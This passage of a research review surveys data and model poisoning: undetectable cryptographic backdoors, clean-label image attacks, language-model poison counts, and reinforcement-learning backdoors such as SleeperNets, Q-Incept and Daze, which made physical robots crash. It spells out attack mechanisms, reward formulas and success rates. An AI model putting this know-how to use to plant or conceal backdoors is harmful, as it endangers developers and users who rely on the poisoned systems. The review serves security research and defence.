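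Rakhsha and colleagues proved that an attacker needs to check the target policy only against policies that differ from it in exactly one state, rather than against every other policy. With 100 states and two actions, that means checking 100 of the 2¹⁰⁰ policies. Their program found a reward attack on an environment of this size in less than a second.

They also proved that an attack on rewards is always possible, but an attack on transitions, which changes where each action leads, may not be. For instance, if every state and action earns the same reward, where the agent goes makes no difference. In their four-state test environment, no transition attack could achieve a margin above 0.85. *Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks* (Rakhsha, Radanovic and Devidze, 2020), a longer version, lets the attacker change both rewards and transitions.

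These proofs assume that the attacker knows every reward and transition probability, and that the agent can reach every state under any policy. These assumptions are reasonable for a small stock-control problem with a few dozen states. But a robot with a camera has too many possible states to list, let alone to know the probabilities of moving between them. The theorems show that controlling rewards gives an attacker a lot of power, but they don't establish how much tampering an attack on a realistic agent would take. The later SleeperNets attack has its own guarantee.

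### A guarantee for agents trained on recordings

In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns from a fixed set of recorded episodes instead of by acting. Wu, Li and colleagues (2022) adapted voting to this setting in *COPA*. They divided the episodes into 50 parts, trained a policy on each, and let the policies vote on every action. As with classifiers, the margin of the vote shows how many episodes an attacker could add or remove without changing the chosen action.

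But a guarantee for each action doesn't guarantee the whole task, because one wrong action can put the agent in a situation it would never have reached otherwise, where the votes may be much closer. Wu and colleagues therefore wrote a program that searches every sequence of actions the poison could cause. The lowest total reward among these sequences is the guaranteed minimum.

Wu and colleagues tested the method on the Atari games Freeway and Breakout and on a simulated highway. The method tolerated the most poison in Freeway. The right action in that game tends to stay the same from one moment to the next, so they could strengthen the guarantee by pooling votes over several recent steps. In the other two environments the right action changes quickly, and pooling often weakened the guarantee.

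The guarantee for total reward also requires an environment where the same action in the same state always has the same result. COPA protects only agents trained on a fixed set of recordings, and only when the attacker can alter a limited number of them. It doesn't apply to an agent that learns by acting in a simulator the attacker controls. *Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) continues this line of work.

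### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Voting can protect a developer who controls training, but someone who buys a finished model can only inspect it. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that inspection can fail completely. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company delivers an accurate model but keeps a secret key. The key lets the company get any application approved by making tiny changes to it, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested.

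Their first construction works on any classifier and uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The altered model checks whether the input contains a valid signature and changes its answer if it does. Without the key, finding even one input on which the altered model differs from the original would require forging a signature. The proof assumes that forgery is infeasible, as much of internet security already does. It covers only tests that give the model inputs and look at its answers, so someone who reads the model's code might still notice the signature check.

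The second construction is harder to defend against but works on fewer models. The company runs the agreed training method on the agreed data and tampers only with the method's random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that no efficient test can then distinguish the model from an honestly trained one, even if the bank sees all the weights, the training data and the random numbers. The proof assumes that certain problems, such as a lattice problem related to modern encryption, have no efficient solution. It applies to two simple kinds of model built on randomly chosen features, one of them a neural network with a single hidden layer. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether the same can be done with other popular training methods.

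The bank has some ways to protect itself without finding the backdoor. It could supply the random numbers and demand a mathematical proof that the company used them, though this works only if the bank knows how the model should be trained. It could also add random noise to each application before the model sees it, which helps only if the bank knows roughly how large the attacker's changes are. A little further training may not help, because the signature backdoor can survive it.

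This theorem is about model poisoning because the attacker is a malicious supplier. Goldwasser and colleagues thought that backdoors planted through data would "likely fail to be undetectable", because existing tests detect their statistical traces.

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, has since proved a related limit on data poisoning. A backdoor planted only through the labels or answers attached to training examples works only if the model learns from those examples which inputs contain the trigger. A defender with equally many labelled examples could repeat the training and learn the same rule, so a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn this way is also too hard for the attacker to plant. Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attacker and the defender both succeeded when the trigger depended on one secret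 position in the input, and both did no better than chance when it depended on a hard cryptographic problem.

To apply this theorem, the defender needs the model's weights and a collection of inputs already sorted into those that trigger the backdoor and those that don't. Kaneko expects such collections to come from deliberate attempts to break the model or from incident investigations, so the theorem mainly helps a defender who already knows that something is wrong. It also does not cover attackers who tailor the training inputs to the secret rule.

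### Why might a fixed number of documents be enough?

Nobody appears to have proved why a roughly constant poison count should plant a backdoor in a language model. The closest results are about much simpler models. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) deals with attacks that need only a single poisoned example. It also cites an earlier result for linear classifiers, in which the required number is of the order of

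(d + 1 + log(1/δ)) / ε

where d is the number of input features, ε is the error allowed in the backdoor, and δ is the chance that the attack fails altogether. With 1,000 features and an error of 10%, that comes to roughly 10,000 examples, give or take a constant factor. The size of the training set doesn't appear in the formula at all.

This could happen in a linear model, which gives each feature a weight and adds up the results. If the trigger is a feature that never occurs in clean data, the clean examples contain no information about its weight, however many there are, so the poisoned examples alone determine it. A rare phrase might work as a trigger in a language model for a similar reason. However, a language model uses the same weights for many phrases, so training on clean text can disturb what the model learned from the poisoned examples.

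*When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (2026) analyses a simple classifier trained on normally distributed data. As the trigger in the training data becomes stronger, the classifier needs less and less weight on the trigger to fit the poisoned examples, and it ends up close to a classifier without a backdoor.

Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, come closer to real pretraining, but they study how much poisoning worsens a model's predictions of clean text instead of studying backdoors. They trained language models at different poisoning rates and found that the damage was roughly proportional to a non-integer power of the rate. This was surprising because they also proved that the damage should generally grow with the square of the rate if training responds smoothly to poison.

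Their explanation is that rare, extreme examples carry much of the information in the data. A learner that ignores these examples loses that information, while one that uses them is more affected by the poison. Halder and colleagues solved a simplified model of this trade-off exactly and found that the power depends on how much data there is for each parameter. For one possible distribution of the data, it is 0.6 when data and parameters grow together and 1.33 when data are far more plentiful than parameters. Cutting the poisoning rate to a tenth would then reduce the damage about fourfold in the first case and more than twentyfold in the second. So the visible harm from a fixed number of poisoned documents should shrink as the training set grows. The theory doesn't cover whether a backdoor in those documents would still work.

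As an explanation, Souly and colleagues suggest, but haven't tested, that for poisoning to work, a model has to go through a certain number of training updates that include poison, however much clean data it sees in between. Later experiments suggest that a full explanation would be more complicated. In *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), the number of poisoned examples needed in fine-tuning seemed to depend on how many examples the model processed per update. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, even 50,000 poisoned documents barely planted a more complex behaviour.

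A useful theory would predict how many poisoned examples an attack needs, given the trigger, the planted behaviour and the training method, and whether the backdoor would survive post-training. It would also give a minimum below which every attack must fail. None of the work described here does any of this for language models. A developer training a model a hundred times larger than the largest one Souly and colleagues tested can therefore only extrapolate from experiments on smaller models to judge whether 250 poisoned documents would still be enough.

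## Experiments on supervised classifiers

Most of the well-known poisoning attacks on image classifiers date from 2012 to 2020. They showed that a few poisoned images can be enough for an attack to succeed, but later tests showed that many of these attacks relied on favourable conditions.

### Early attacks with false labels

Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, attacked classifiers that separate two classes with a boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples. They trained each classifier on 100 images to distinguish two handwritten digits, such as 7 and 1. They gave one image the wrong label and adjusted its pixels in small steps to raise the error as far as they could. In their example runs, this single image raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%. To find the worst case, they assumed that the attacker knew all the training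 data, which they admitted was generally unrealistic. A classifier with only 100 training images is also unusually easy to disturb.

In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) studied backdoors in neural networks. Their attacker is a company hired to train a model, so it controls the whole training process. In the simplest test, they added copies of handwritten digits to the training data, each with one bright pixel in the corner and a false label. The trained network gave the false label to more than 99.9% of marked digits, while its error on ordinary digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points. The attack worked with 10% of the training images poisoned, far more than an outsider could usually manage.

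Gu and colleagues then trained a detector on 8,612 images of American traffic signs, using a small sticker as the trigger. The detector classified more than 90% of stop signs with the sticker as speed-limit signs. It made the same mistake on a photograph of a real stop sign with a yellow Post-it note on it. In another version, the sticker was meant to cause any wrong answer, and accuracy on signs with the sticker fell to 1.3%. The sticker itself explains a small part of this effect, because it also lowered the accuracy of a detector trained on clean data, from 90% to 82%.

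They also retrained the last layers of a backdoored network on clean images of Swedish signs to test whether the backdoor would survive. It did, but in a much weaker form. The retrained network was 74.9% accurate on ordinary signs and 61.6% accurate on signs with the sticker, compared with 72.7% and 70.2% for a network that started from a clean model.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, assumed an attacker who knows neither the model nor the rest of the training data and can only add a few labelled images. They added five slightly altered copies of one photograph, labelled as somebody else, to a face recognition dataset of about 600,000 images of 1,283 people. In all ten repetitions, the system classified further altered copies as that other person.

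A wearable trigger required more poisoned photographs. With 57 of them, the system mistook people wearing purple sunglasses for the chosen person about 90% of the time. When Chen and colleagues made the glasses in the poisoned photographs faint to avoid notice, the purple sunglasses still worked, but a pair with black frames succeeded only 7% of the time.

Fifty-seven poisoned images among 600,000 is a poisoning rate of about 0.01%, but all 57 had the same label. The average person in the dataset had fewer than 500 images, so the poisoned ones would make up roughly a tenth of that person's training images. A poisoning rate that is very low overall can therefore be high within one class.

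### How a correctly labelled image can shift a decision

All of these attackers could attach false labels, which a human checker might notice. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) showed in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* that an attacker can poison a classifier without false labels.

Most of the layers in an image classifier turn the picture into a list of numbers called features, which describe things such as shapes and textures. The last layer draws a boundary between the classes according to those features. Two pictures can look quite different to a person and still have nearly the same features. The attack works as follows:

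1. The attacker chooses a target, for example a particular photograph of a fish that the model should later classify as a dog.
2. The attacker makes small changes to a photograph of a dog until its features nearly match those of the fish. It still looks like a dog, and an honest labeller labels it "dog".
3. The developer trains the last layer on this photograph along with the clean ones. To fit the label, training moves the boundary until the altered photograph is on the dog side.
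4. The fish has nearly the same features, so it ends up on the dog side too, although nobody has altered or mislabelled it.

Shafahi and colleagues tried this attack 1,099 times on a network trained to tell dogs from fish, with a different target image each time. One altered image among about 1,800 training images was enough to make the network misclassify the target every time, and overall accuracy fell by only 0.2 percentage points on average. The test favoured the attacker because the network's last layer had 2,048 weights, more than the number of training images, so it could fit every image exactly, including the poisoned one. They warn that a 100% success rate isn't possible in general.

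The attack was much harder when the developer retrained all the layers, because training could then change the features instead of the boundary. This moved the altered photograph back among the ordinary ones and left the target where it was. Shafahi and colleagues needed about 50 poisoned images, each with a faint copy of the target blended in, and succeeded at most 60% of the time.

Later attacks tried to remove these limits. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (Zhu, 2019) dealt with attackers who don't know the victim's model. Its method, Convex Polytope, surrounds the target's features with those of several poisoned images, so any straight boundary that puts all the poisoned images on one side puts the target there too. *MetaPoison* (2020) reported the first clean-label success against networks trained from random starting weights.

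*Witches' Brew* (Geiping, 2020) describes an attack that alters training images so that the weight changes they cause point in the same direction as those that would teach the model the wrong answer for the target. Training on these images gradually moves the model toward that mistake. This was the first attack to cause a targeted error in a modern network trained from scratch on the full ImageNet dataset, a large collection of photographs.

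### The same attacks under common conditions

By 2020 many published success rates were high, but each team had chosen its own model, training method and test images. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2020) rebuilt four attacks on CIFAR-10. Two were Feature Collision, from *Poison Frogs*, and Zhu's Convex Polytope. The other two, Clean-Label Backdoor and Hidden-Trigger Backdoor, plant a backdoor using poisoned images that are meant to look normal and correctly labelled.

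Schwarzschild and colleagues first reproduced each attack roughly as its inventors had tested it, then changed one condition at a time. They ran 100 trials per test with randomly chosen images, while the original papers had used as few as ten. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) in percent.

| Condition | Feature Collision | Convex Polytope | Clean-Label Backdoor | Hidden-Trigger Backdoor |
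|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to the original test | 92 | 88 | 86 | 69 |
| Usual training method, with images randomly cropped and flipped | 51 | 12 | 1 | 11 |
| A common modern network as the victim | 4 | 88 (no change needed) | 80 | 18 |
| Smaller changes to the poisoned images | 7 | 80 | 10 | 59 |
| First stage of training on a separate dataset | 16 | 100 | 2 | 25 |
| Attacker doesn't know the type of network | 4 | 16 | 86 (no change needed) | 2 |

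Image training routinely uses random cropping and flipping, but none of the original-style tests included it. It presumably works against poisoning because the attacker has tuned the pixels for one exact view of the image. The main text of the paper gives 19% for Convex Polytope instead of 12%, but either figure is a steep fall from 88%.

More realistic conditions did not always weaken an attack. Convex Polytope's success rate rose to 100% when the network was first trained on a separate dataset, as is normal when developers reuse a model. So we can't discount every published result by a fixed amount.

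Some of the poisoned images were also visibly altered. Feature Collision produced one unrecognisable image of a cat, which a person checking the data would probably have thrown out. Reducing the changes until they were hard to see lowered that attack's success rate to 7%.

The targeted attacks were also weak because they aim at one exact photograph, and someone who wants a system to overlook their car can't know which photograph a roadside camera will take. Schwarzschild and colleagues simulated a different photograph by flipping the target image horizontally. Feature Collision then succeeded 7% of the time and Convex Polytope 40%. The researchers expected a real change of scene to be even harder for the attacker.

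They also kept the poisoning rate at 1% while increasing the training set from 500 images to 50,000. Convex Polytope's success rate fell from 100% to 26%, while Clean-Label Backdoor's rose from 6% to 92%, so the poisoning rate alone couldn't predict success even for one dataset. Souly and colleagues made a similar point about language models some years later, but the image results went in both directions and showed no fixed number of poisoned images that was enough for an attack to succeed.

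To make later comparisons fair, Schwarzschild and colleagues set up a benchmark with the same randomly chosen images for every attack, a strict limit on visible changes, and 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images poisoned. They added Witches' Brew and Bullseye Polytope, a newer relative of Convex Polytope. These are the success rates in percent:

| Attack | Only the last layer trained, model known to the attacker | Only the last layer trained, model unknown | Whole network trained from scratch |
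|---|---|---|---|
| Feature Collision | 22 | 7 | 1.3 |
| Convex Polytope | 33 | 7 | 0.7 |
| Bullseye Polytope | 85 | 8.5 | 2.3 |
| Witches' Brew | Not tested | Not tested | 26 |
| Clean-Label Backdoor | 5 | 6.5 | 1 |
| Hidden-Trigger Backdoor | 10 | 9.5 | 2.7 |

With 100 trials per network, the margin of error on the smallest figures is about five points, so five of the six attacks had no clear effect on networks trained from scratch. The 26% for Witches' Brew is an average of 45% on one type of network, 25% on another and 8% on the third, according to the leaderboard published by Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues. No attack was strongest in every test, since Bullseye Polytope did better than Witches' Brew, by 44% to 32%, on TinyImageNet, a larger dataset with 200 classes.

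Attackers can exceed these low success rates. When Schwarzschild and colleagues raised the number of poisoned images from 25 to 250, a tenth of the data used to train the last layer, Feature Collision succeeded 93% of the time against a known model. Its success rate against unknown models was only 17%, but this rose to 69% when the attacker prepared the images using several types of network at once. The researchers concluded that many of the attacks posed no practical threat, but that some recent ones were a cause for concern.

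Tom Goldstein co-wrote this comparison and the papers on *Poison Frogs*, Convex Polytope and Witches' Brew. The comparison reported less success for some of his earlier attacks than the original papers had, so it is unlikely to be a rival's attempt to discredit the field.

### Easy and hard targets

*Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025; revised September 2026) found that success can vary widely from case to case, which the averages above do not show. The experiment used the Witches' Brew attack on 100 photographs of planes from CIFAR-10 and tried to produce each of the nine possible wrong answers for each photograph. Each attempt had eight trials, with 1% of the training data poisoned. The average success rate was 79%. The attack worked in every trial in 59% of cases, but in fewer than 40% of trials in 17% of cases.

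This average is much higher than the 45% measured for a similar network on the earlier benchmark, but Xu and colleagues trained for 40 passes through the data instead of 200, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

Xu and colleagues found that they could often predict, without running an attack, which images would be hard to poison. They trained 100 clean networks and recorded how consistently the networks classified each test image correctly during training. For planes, the attack succeeded 47% of the time on the most consistently classified images and 94% on the least consistent ones. Clean networks already misclassified some of the easy targets most of the time, including one car that they classified correctly less than 3% of the time.

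The gap was wider when the attacker had less poison. For photographs of dogs, 1% poison worked almost every time on both groups, but 0.1% worked 26% of the time on the consistent images and 66% on the inconsistent ones. An attacker who needs one particular image misclassified may therefore succeed much less often than the average suggests, while one who can choose among many targets succeeds more often.

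The prediction method failed on TinyImageNet, where images it predicted would be hard to poison were sometimes easier to poison than those it predicted would be easy. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the small number of training images per class. There is good evidence from CIFAR-10 that some images are harder to poison than others, but it's too early to rely on the method to find vulnerable images in other datasets.

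### Backdoors against defences

*BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) is the largest comparison of backdoor attacks and defences. It covers 11,492 pairings of an attack with a defence, using 12 attacks, 16 defences, four types of network, four image datasets and poisoning rates from 0.1% to 10%. Some defences filter suspicious images out of the training data. Others repair a trained model by training it further on clean images or by removing the neurons that seem to respond to the trigger.

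With 5% of the data poisoned, most defences weakened the backdoor without much loss of performance on clean data. The original BadNets patch was particularly easy to remove, so a new defence that beats only that patch has passed an easy test. But the faint pattern that Chen and colleagues blended over whole images in 2017 resisted most defences on all four datasets. Most defences also did clearly worse on Tiny ImageNet than on the three simpler datasets.

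Adding more poison sometimes helped the defender. When the defence was further training on a small set of clean images, the attack's success rate first rose with the poisoning rate and then fell sharply. Wu and colleagues looked at one attack in detail. At a 5% poisoning rate, the backdoored network already classified 99% of the clean images correctly, so further training changed it little. At 10% it classified only 92% correctly, and the larger corrections that followed also damaged the backdoor. When the defence instead filtered the training data, a higher poisoning rate usually led to a higher success rate, presumably because the filter missed more poisoned images.

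A defence can also stop a network from giving the attacker's chosen answer without restoring the correct one. For example, the network may no longer call a marked stop sign a speed-limit sign but may still misclassify it in some other way. Wu and colleagues found that this happened more often on datasets with more classes. An attacker who only wants the system to fail could still benefit from a backdoor that has been counted as removed.

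*BackdoorBench* describes the field as an arms race in which researchers base a new attack or defence on some assumption, and others soon defeat it by breaking that assumption. Schwarzschild and colleagues noted in 2020 that attacks designed to avoid detection were still relatively unexplored. *BackdoorBench* includes some newer attacks of this kind, but it still tests published attacks against published defences. A good score shows that a defence can handle known attacks, but someone who studies that defence may still find a way around it. Defences based on voting avoid this problem because they come with guarantees, but they considerably reduce accuracy.

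### What makes this record mature

Research on classifiers has several strengths that research on reinforcement learning agents and language models often lacks:

- It has shared benchmarks with fixed rules. To join the leaderboard of Schwarzschild and colleagues, researchers have to publish their poisoned images so that others can check the result.
- Other teams have repeated the main attacks. Wu and colleagues reimplemented the 2017 backdoors, and Xu and colleagues ran Witches' Brew tens of thousands of times.
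- Researchers have done ablations, in which they change one part of an experiment and keep the rest the same. This is how we know that ordinary cropping and flipping can defeat an attack that otherwise works 86% of the time.
- Researchers have tried to break one another's defences, and have often succeeded.

Studies should also compare the poisoned model with a clean one, although not all do. This comparison is especially important for backdoors, because Reese and colleagues found that models can develop very similar weaknesses without an attacker, by learning shortcuts such as associating cows with grass.

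### Where the record is still weak

Most of this evidence comes from very small images, 32 pixels wide in CIFAR-10 and 64 in Tiny ImageNet. Witches' Brew was also tested on full ImageNet, but repeating that test 72,000 times, as Xu and colleagues did with CIFAR-10, would be impractical. Defences performed worse on Tiny ImageNet, which suggests that results from the smallest datasets may overstate the protection they provide.

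New work doesn't always fill these gaps. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) compares two attacks and leaves clean-label poisoning, modern image networks and stronger defences to future work.

Many experiments also give the attacker generous access. In Gu and colleagues' experiments, the attacker runs the training. Xu and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the training data, the type of network and the training method, because attacks prepared on a substitute model do much worse. Poisoning 1% of a dataset may also be difficult. Schwarzschild and colleagues searched Google Images for each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and found that the largest source supplied between 5 and 14 of the first 100 results. In a dataset with 1,000 classes of equal size, an attacker who controlled 10% of one class would control only 0.01% of the whole dataset.

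Which success rates are relevant depends on how the victim builds the model. If a developer trains a network from scratch and keeps the design private, the low success rates against networks trained from scratch are the better guide for clean-label attacks. But Shafahi and colleagues pointed out in 2018 that many developers download a public network and train only the last layer. The attacker can download the same network, so the 85% for Bullseye Polytope is then more relevant than the 8.5%.

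## Experiments on reinforcement learning agents

A reinforcement learning agent, unlike an image classifier, collects its own training data, so anything that changes its behaviour also changes what it learns from next. If poisoning makes a driving agent crash early in every episode, the agent sees little of the rest of the road, and its ordinary driving gets worse too. The attacker has to avoid this side effect, but can tamper with rewards as well as observations, and sometimes with the agent's actions.

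An agent will also accept a poor reward now if better ones follow, so a bonus that changes its choice in one situation may be too small to do so in another.

In most of these studies, an attack counts as successful if the agent takes the attacker's chosen action when it sees the trigger. The attack success rate (ASR) can be a poor guide to harm. In the Atari game Breakout, the player can often stand still for several steps without harm, while one wrong step in Frogger can end the game. The return (the total reward over an episode), measured with and without the trigger, is a better guide.

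### Changing the rewards

Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues published one of the first such attacks, TrojDRL, in 2019. On some training steps, it adds a small mark to the screen of an Atari game and replaces the reward with +1 if the agent takes the attacker's target action and −1 otherwise. A stronger version also sometimes forces the agent to take the target action.

When Rathbun and colleagues tested the TrojDRL attack without forced actions for their SleeperNets paper, it succeeded 99.8% of the time in Breakout but only 57.2% in a simulated motorway merge. In a car racing game, it also cut the agent's ordinary return by about three quarters, which any developer would notice.

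A small example shows how fixed rewards can fail. Suppose the agent sees the mark at a point where carrying on leads to future rewards worth 10, while the target action ends the game with no further reward. If the agent discounts the future by a factor of 0.9, the target action is worth only its bonus of 1, while carrying on is worth 9 minus a penalty of 1, or 8, so the agent carries on. A larger bonus would fix this case but could cause problems in other tasks. Rathbun and colleagues constructed a task in which the agent starts to prefer a slow route to a fast one because the slow route offers more chances to collect the bonus. They proved that fixed rewards cannot guarantee both a working backdoor and normal behaviour in every environment, however large the bonus.

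SleeperNets instead adjusts the reward to the situation. On a marked step, the agent receives

1 − γV(s′) for the target action, and −γV(s′) for any other,

where s′ is the next state, V(s′) is the total reward the agent can expect from there under its current policy, and γ is the discount factor. The subtracted term cancels the future. In the example, carrying on is now worth −9 + 9 = 0, and the target action is still worth 1. The attack also corrects the reward on the preceding step, so that the marks don't make the routes leading to them more or less attractive.

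Rathbun and colleagues proved that the best policy in the altered environment always takes the target action when the mark is present and is otherwise the best policy for the original task. The proof assumes that the mark never occurs naturally and that the attacker knows V exactly. In practice, SleeperNets waits until an episode has finished and estimates V from the rewards that followed, and training only approximates the best policy.

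In six simulated environments, with three training runs in each, the SleeperNets attack had a success rate of 100%. Without the trigger, the poisoned agents' average return was at least 96.5% of an unpoisoned agent's. But for a simulated robot car, that figure had a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, so three runs are too few to rule out a modest loss of performance.

The poisoning rate fell as low as 0.0006% in a bitcoin trading task. The attack stopped poisoning whenever its success rate was already 100%, and the remaining clean steps lowered the average, so 0.0006% is not the minimum rate the attack needs.

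### Keeping the rewards plausible

To offset high expected future rewards, an attacker must insert a large negative reward. In the Atari game Q\*bert, ordinary training rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the SleeperNets and TrojDRL attacks inserted values from about −5 to +6. A check for rewards the game cannot produce would catch both attacks, and many training programs already clip rewards to a narrow range.

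Rathbun, Oprea and Amato (2025), in *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, therefore required every attack to stay within the range of rewards already seen. They also introduced an attack designed for this limit, Q-Incept, which rewrites the agent's records after an episode. It picks out steps on which the agent's action seems to have been a good one, adds the mark to the observation, and replaces the recorded action with the target action. Training then credits the target action with the good result. These are the success rates over five training runs:

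| Environment | Poisoning rate | Q-Incept | SleeperNets | TrojDRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 0.1% | 100% | 100% | 99.3% |
| Robot car | 0.1% | 100% | 87.0% | 54.0% |
| Q\*bert | 0.3% | 100% | 55.6% | 22.5% |
| Pacman | 0.3% | 100% | 11.3% | 13.5% |
| Frogger | 0.3% | 100% | 0% | 4.4% |
| Defending a computer network | 1% | 93.2% | 0.1% | 5.6% |
| Motorway merge | 10% | 61.6% | 1.5% | 1.2% |

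So SleeperNets' 100% success rate in its own paper depended on rewards that a simple filter would remove. Breakout is an especially easy test, since every attack succeeds in it. In the network task, Q-Incept's success rate fell to 30.6% when the poisoning rate was halved and stayed below 5% without the rewritten actions.

The motorway merge was hard to poison even when the attacker altered a tenth of the steps. Rathbun and colleagues think one reason is that the task gives only positive rewards, so the attacker cannot punish the agent for ignoring the mark. A task's design may therefore offer some protection, although an attack that works 62% of the time is still serious.

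### A simulator that never touches the reward

All three attacks require access to the training process. In *Beware Untrusted Simulators*, Rathbun, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied a supplier who only publishes a simulator. Common robotics simulators receive the agent's actions and return the new state. The developer's own code then calculates the reward, which the supplier can neither see nor change.

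Their attack, Daze, relies on random actions being a bad idea in almost any task. On a small share of steps, the simulator shows the agent a trigger. If the agent responds with the target action, the simulator only removes the trigger from the scene. If the agent does anything else, the simulator replaces its choices with random actions for several steps, which usually lowers the return, so the agent learns to take the target action. Rathbun and colleagues proved that the best policy in such a simulator always takes the target action when the trigger appears, provided that random actions are never part of a good policy for the original task.

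Daze succeeded 92–99% of the time on three standard simulated robots with triggers on 1% of steps, and 98–100% of the time in four Atari games with triggers on 0.3% of steps. These trigger rates exclude the steps with random actions, which made up another 0.1–2% of training. On one robot, a hopping leg, showing the trigger eight times as often barely changed the success rate (87% against 86%), but longer spells of random actions raised it from 40% to 96%. The poisoning rate alone is therefore a poor measure of how strong an attack on an agent is.

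On the standard robots, the trigger was an extra number added to the agent's input. This allows a clean comparison between attacks, but a developer might well question why the number was there.

Rathbun and colleagues used more realistic triggers, visible to a depth camera, in two tasks that they also tried on physical robots. In one task, a small wheeled robot had to cross an intersection without hitting another robot, and in the other, a larger robot had to carry a ball to a table. When the trigger was in view, the small robot accelerated into a collision, and the larger one turned sharply left, crashed and dropped the ball. To the researchers' knowledge, this was the first time a reinforcement learning backdoor had caused harmful behaviour in a physical robot.

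But the success rates of 92% and 93% for these tasks come from simulation. The measurements of the physical robots' movements come from two runs per task, in a flat-walled enclosure built to match the simulator closely. These runs show that a backdoor can carry over from simulation to hardware, but not how reliably it would do so in a busy warehouse.

### Natural triggers and hostile opponents

Some triggers that are easy to use in experiments, such as a mark in the corner of the screen, are hard to add to a working robot's view. *Poisoning Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with In-Distribution Triggers* (Ashcraft and Karra, 2021) instead used triggers that could already occur in the environment. The agent had to cross a grid to a green square without stepping in lava. When the lava formed a cross or a T, the altered reward function gave the agent a reward only for walking into that pattern.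 After training, the agent reached the goal in 97 of 100 ordinary tests and walked into the lava in 94 of 100 tests with the pattern.

The researchers also trained one member of a team of pursuers to stop just short of surrounding its prey, a fault that would be easy to mistake for poor training. But the attack assumes that the attacker designs the environment and its rewards, and it often required the trigger to appear in about 10–20% of the training data, far more than later attacks needed.

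Another agent's behaviour can also serve as a trigger. An attacker usually can't edit the images from a self-driving car's camera but can drive another car in front of it. In *BACKDOORL*, Wang, Javed and colleagues (2021) tested this in four simulated contests between two-legged or four-legged figures, such as sumo wrestling and races to a finish line. The attacker, a developer who controls all of the victim's training, trains one policy to win and another to lose as quickly as possible, then trains a single network to imitate both. The network switches to the losing policy after the opponent stands still for a moment.

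| Contest | Victim's wins without the trigger | Victim's wins with the trigger | Victim's losses without the trigger | Victim's losses with the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race, four-legged | 49.9% | 23.8% | 45.0% | 73.8% |
| Race, two-legged | 47.1% | 9.9% | 52.2% | 20.8% |
| Blocking a runner | 49.9% | 17.0% | 50.1% | 83.0% |
| Sumo | 28.1% | 10.9% | 29.7% | 34.4% |

Wang and colleagues emphasise the fall in the victim's wins. In the two-legged race, though, the victim also lost much less often, because most games ended in a tie. An opponent who used the trigger would have won 21% of games instead of 52%. The attack also needed a high poisoning rate. In the four-legged race, the victim still won 44% of games at a rate of 10%, and 26% at a rate of 40%.

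Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *Fox in the Henhouse*, designed an attack that does not require the attacker to control training. Developers often download a ready-made agent for their own agent to practise against, and the attacker supplies that practice partner. The partner plays normally most of the time but occasionally makes a series of trigger moves. If the victim happens to respond with the moves the attacker wants, the partner starts losing on purpose, for example by missing the ball in Pong. This raises the victim's reward without any tampering with the training program.

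The headline figures in the conference summary of *Fox in the Henhouse* are a peak success rate above 90% and an 80% fall in the victim's return, with 3% of the data corrupted. All three need some context:

- Liu and colleagues tested 12 combinations of game, training method and network. The success rate exceeded 90% in only one of them and ranged from 31% to 91%, with a median of about 51%. Networks with a memory were more vulnerable in every game.
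- The large falls in return occurred when the opponent spent 30% of its time on trigger moves. In the Boxing game with the 91% success rate, the victim's return fell by 84% at that level but by only 18% when the opponent spent 10% of its time on them.
- In the published pseudocode, 3% is the chance at each step of normal play that the partner begins the trigger. The trigger lasts four steps and deliberate losing may follow, so the partner behaves oddly on more than 3% of steps.

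Liu and colleagues also describe the attack as hard to notice during training. But in one version of Pong, the victim's return against a normal opponent was 18.9 without poisoning, 15.3 at the 3% setting and 12.2 at 5%. A developer who had trained the same agent before might notice the drop, but one with nothing to compare it to probably wouldn't.

The study includes a useful control that *BACKDOORL* lacked. An unpoisoned Pong agent did slightly better when its opponent made the trigger moves, so the losses in the other runs came from the backdoor and not from the opponent's unusual behavior.

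### Tampering with software or a finished agent

*Beyond Training-time Poisoning* (Vyas, Caron and colleagues, 2025; AAAI conference, 2026) describes two model poisoning attacks, one made before training and one after. The first, TrojanentRL, hides malicious code in the rollout buffer, a software component that stores the agent's recent experience during training. The second, InfrectroRL, edits the weights of a finished agent so that a few artificial neurons respond to a trigger and push the agent towards one action. It needs no training data and takes minutes of computing time.

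Vyas and colleagues tested the attacks on six Atari games, with 150 test episodes. TrojanentRL succeeded more than 96% of the time in Pong, Seaquest and Beam Rider but only 23–31% of the time in the other three. InfrectroRL succeeded at least 99% of the time in every game, and the trigger lowered the return by 73–100%. Without the trigger, the edited agents kept 85–100% of their normal performance. The drop to 85%, in Q\*bert, might make a careful user suspicious.

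Retraining an agent from scratch removes edited weights, but retraining with a compromised component plants the backdoor again. Vyas and colleagues therefore call TrojanentRL completely robust against defences that retrain the agent. This holds only if the developer keeps using the infected code, because retraining with a clean copy of the component would end the attack.

### Defences

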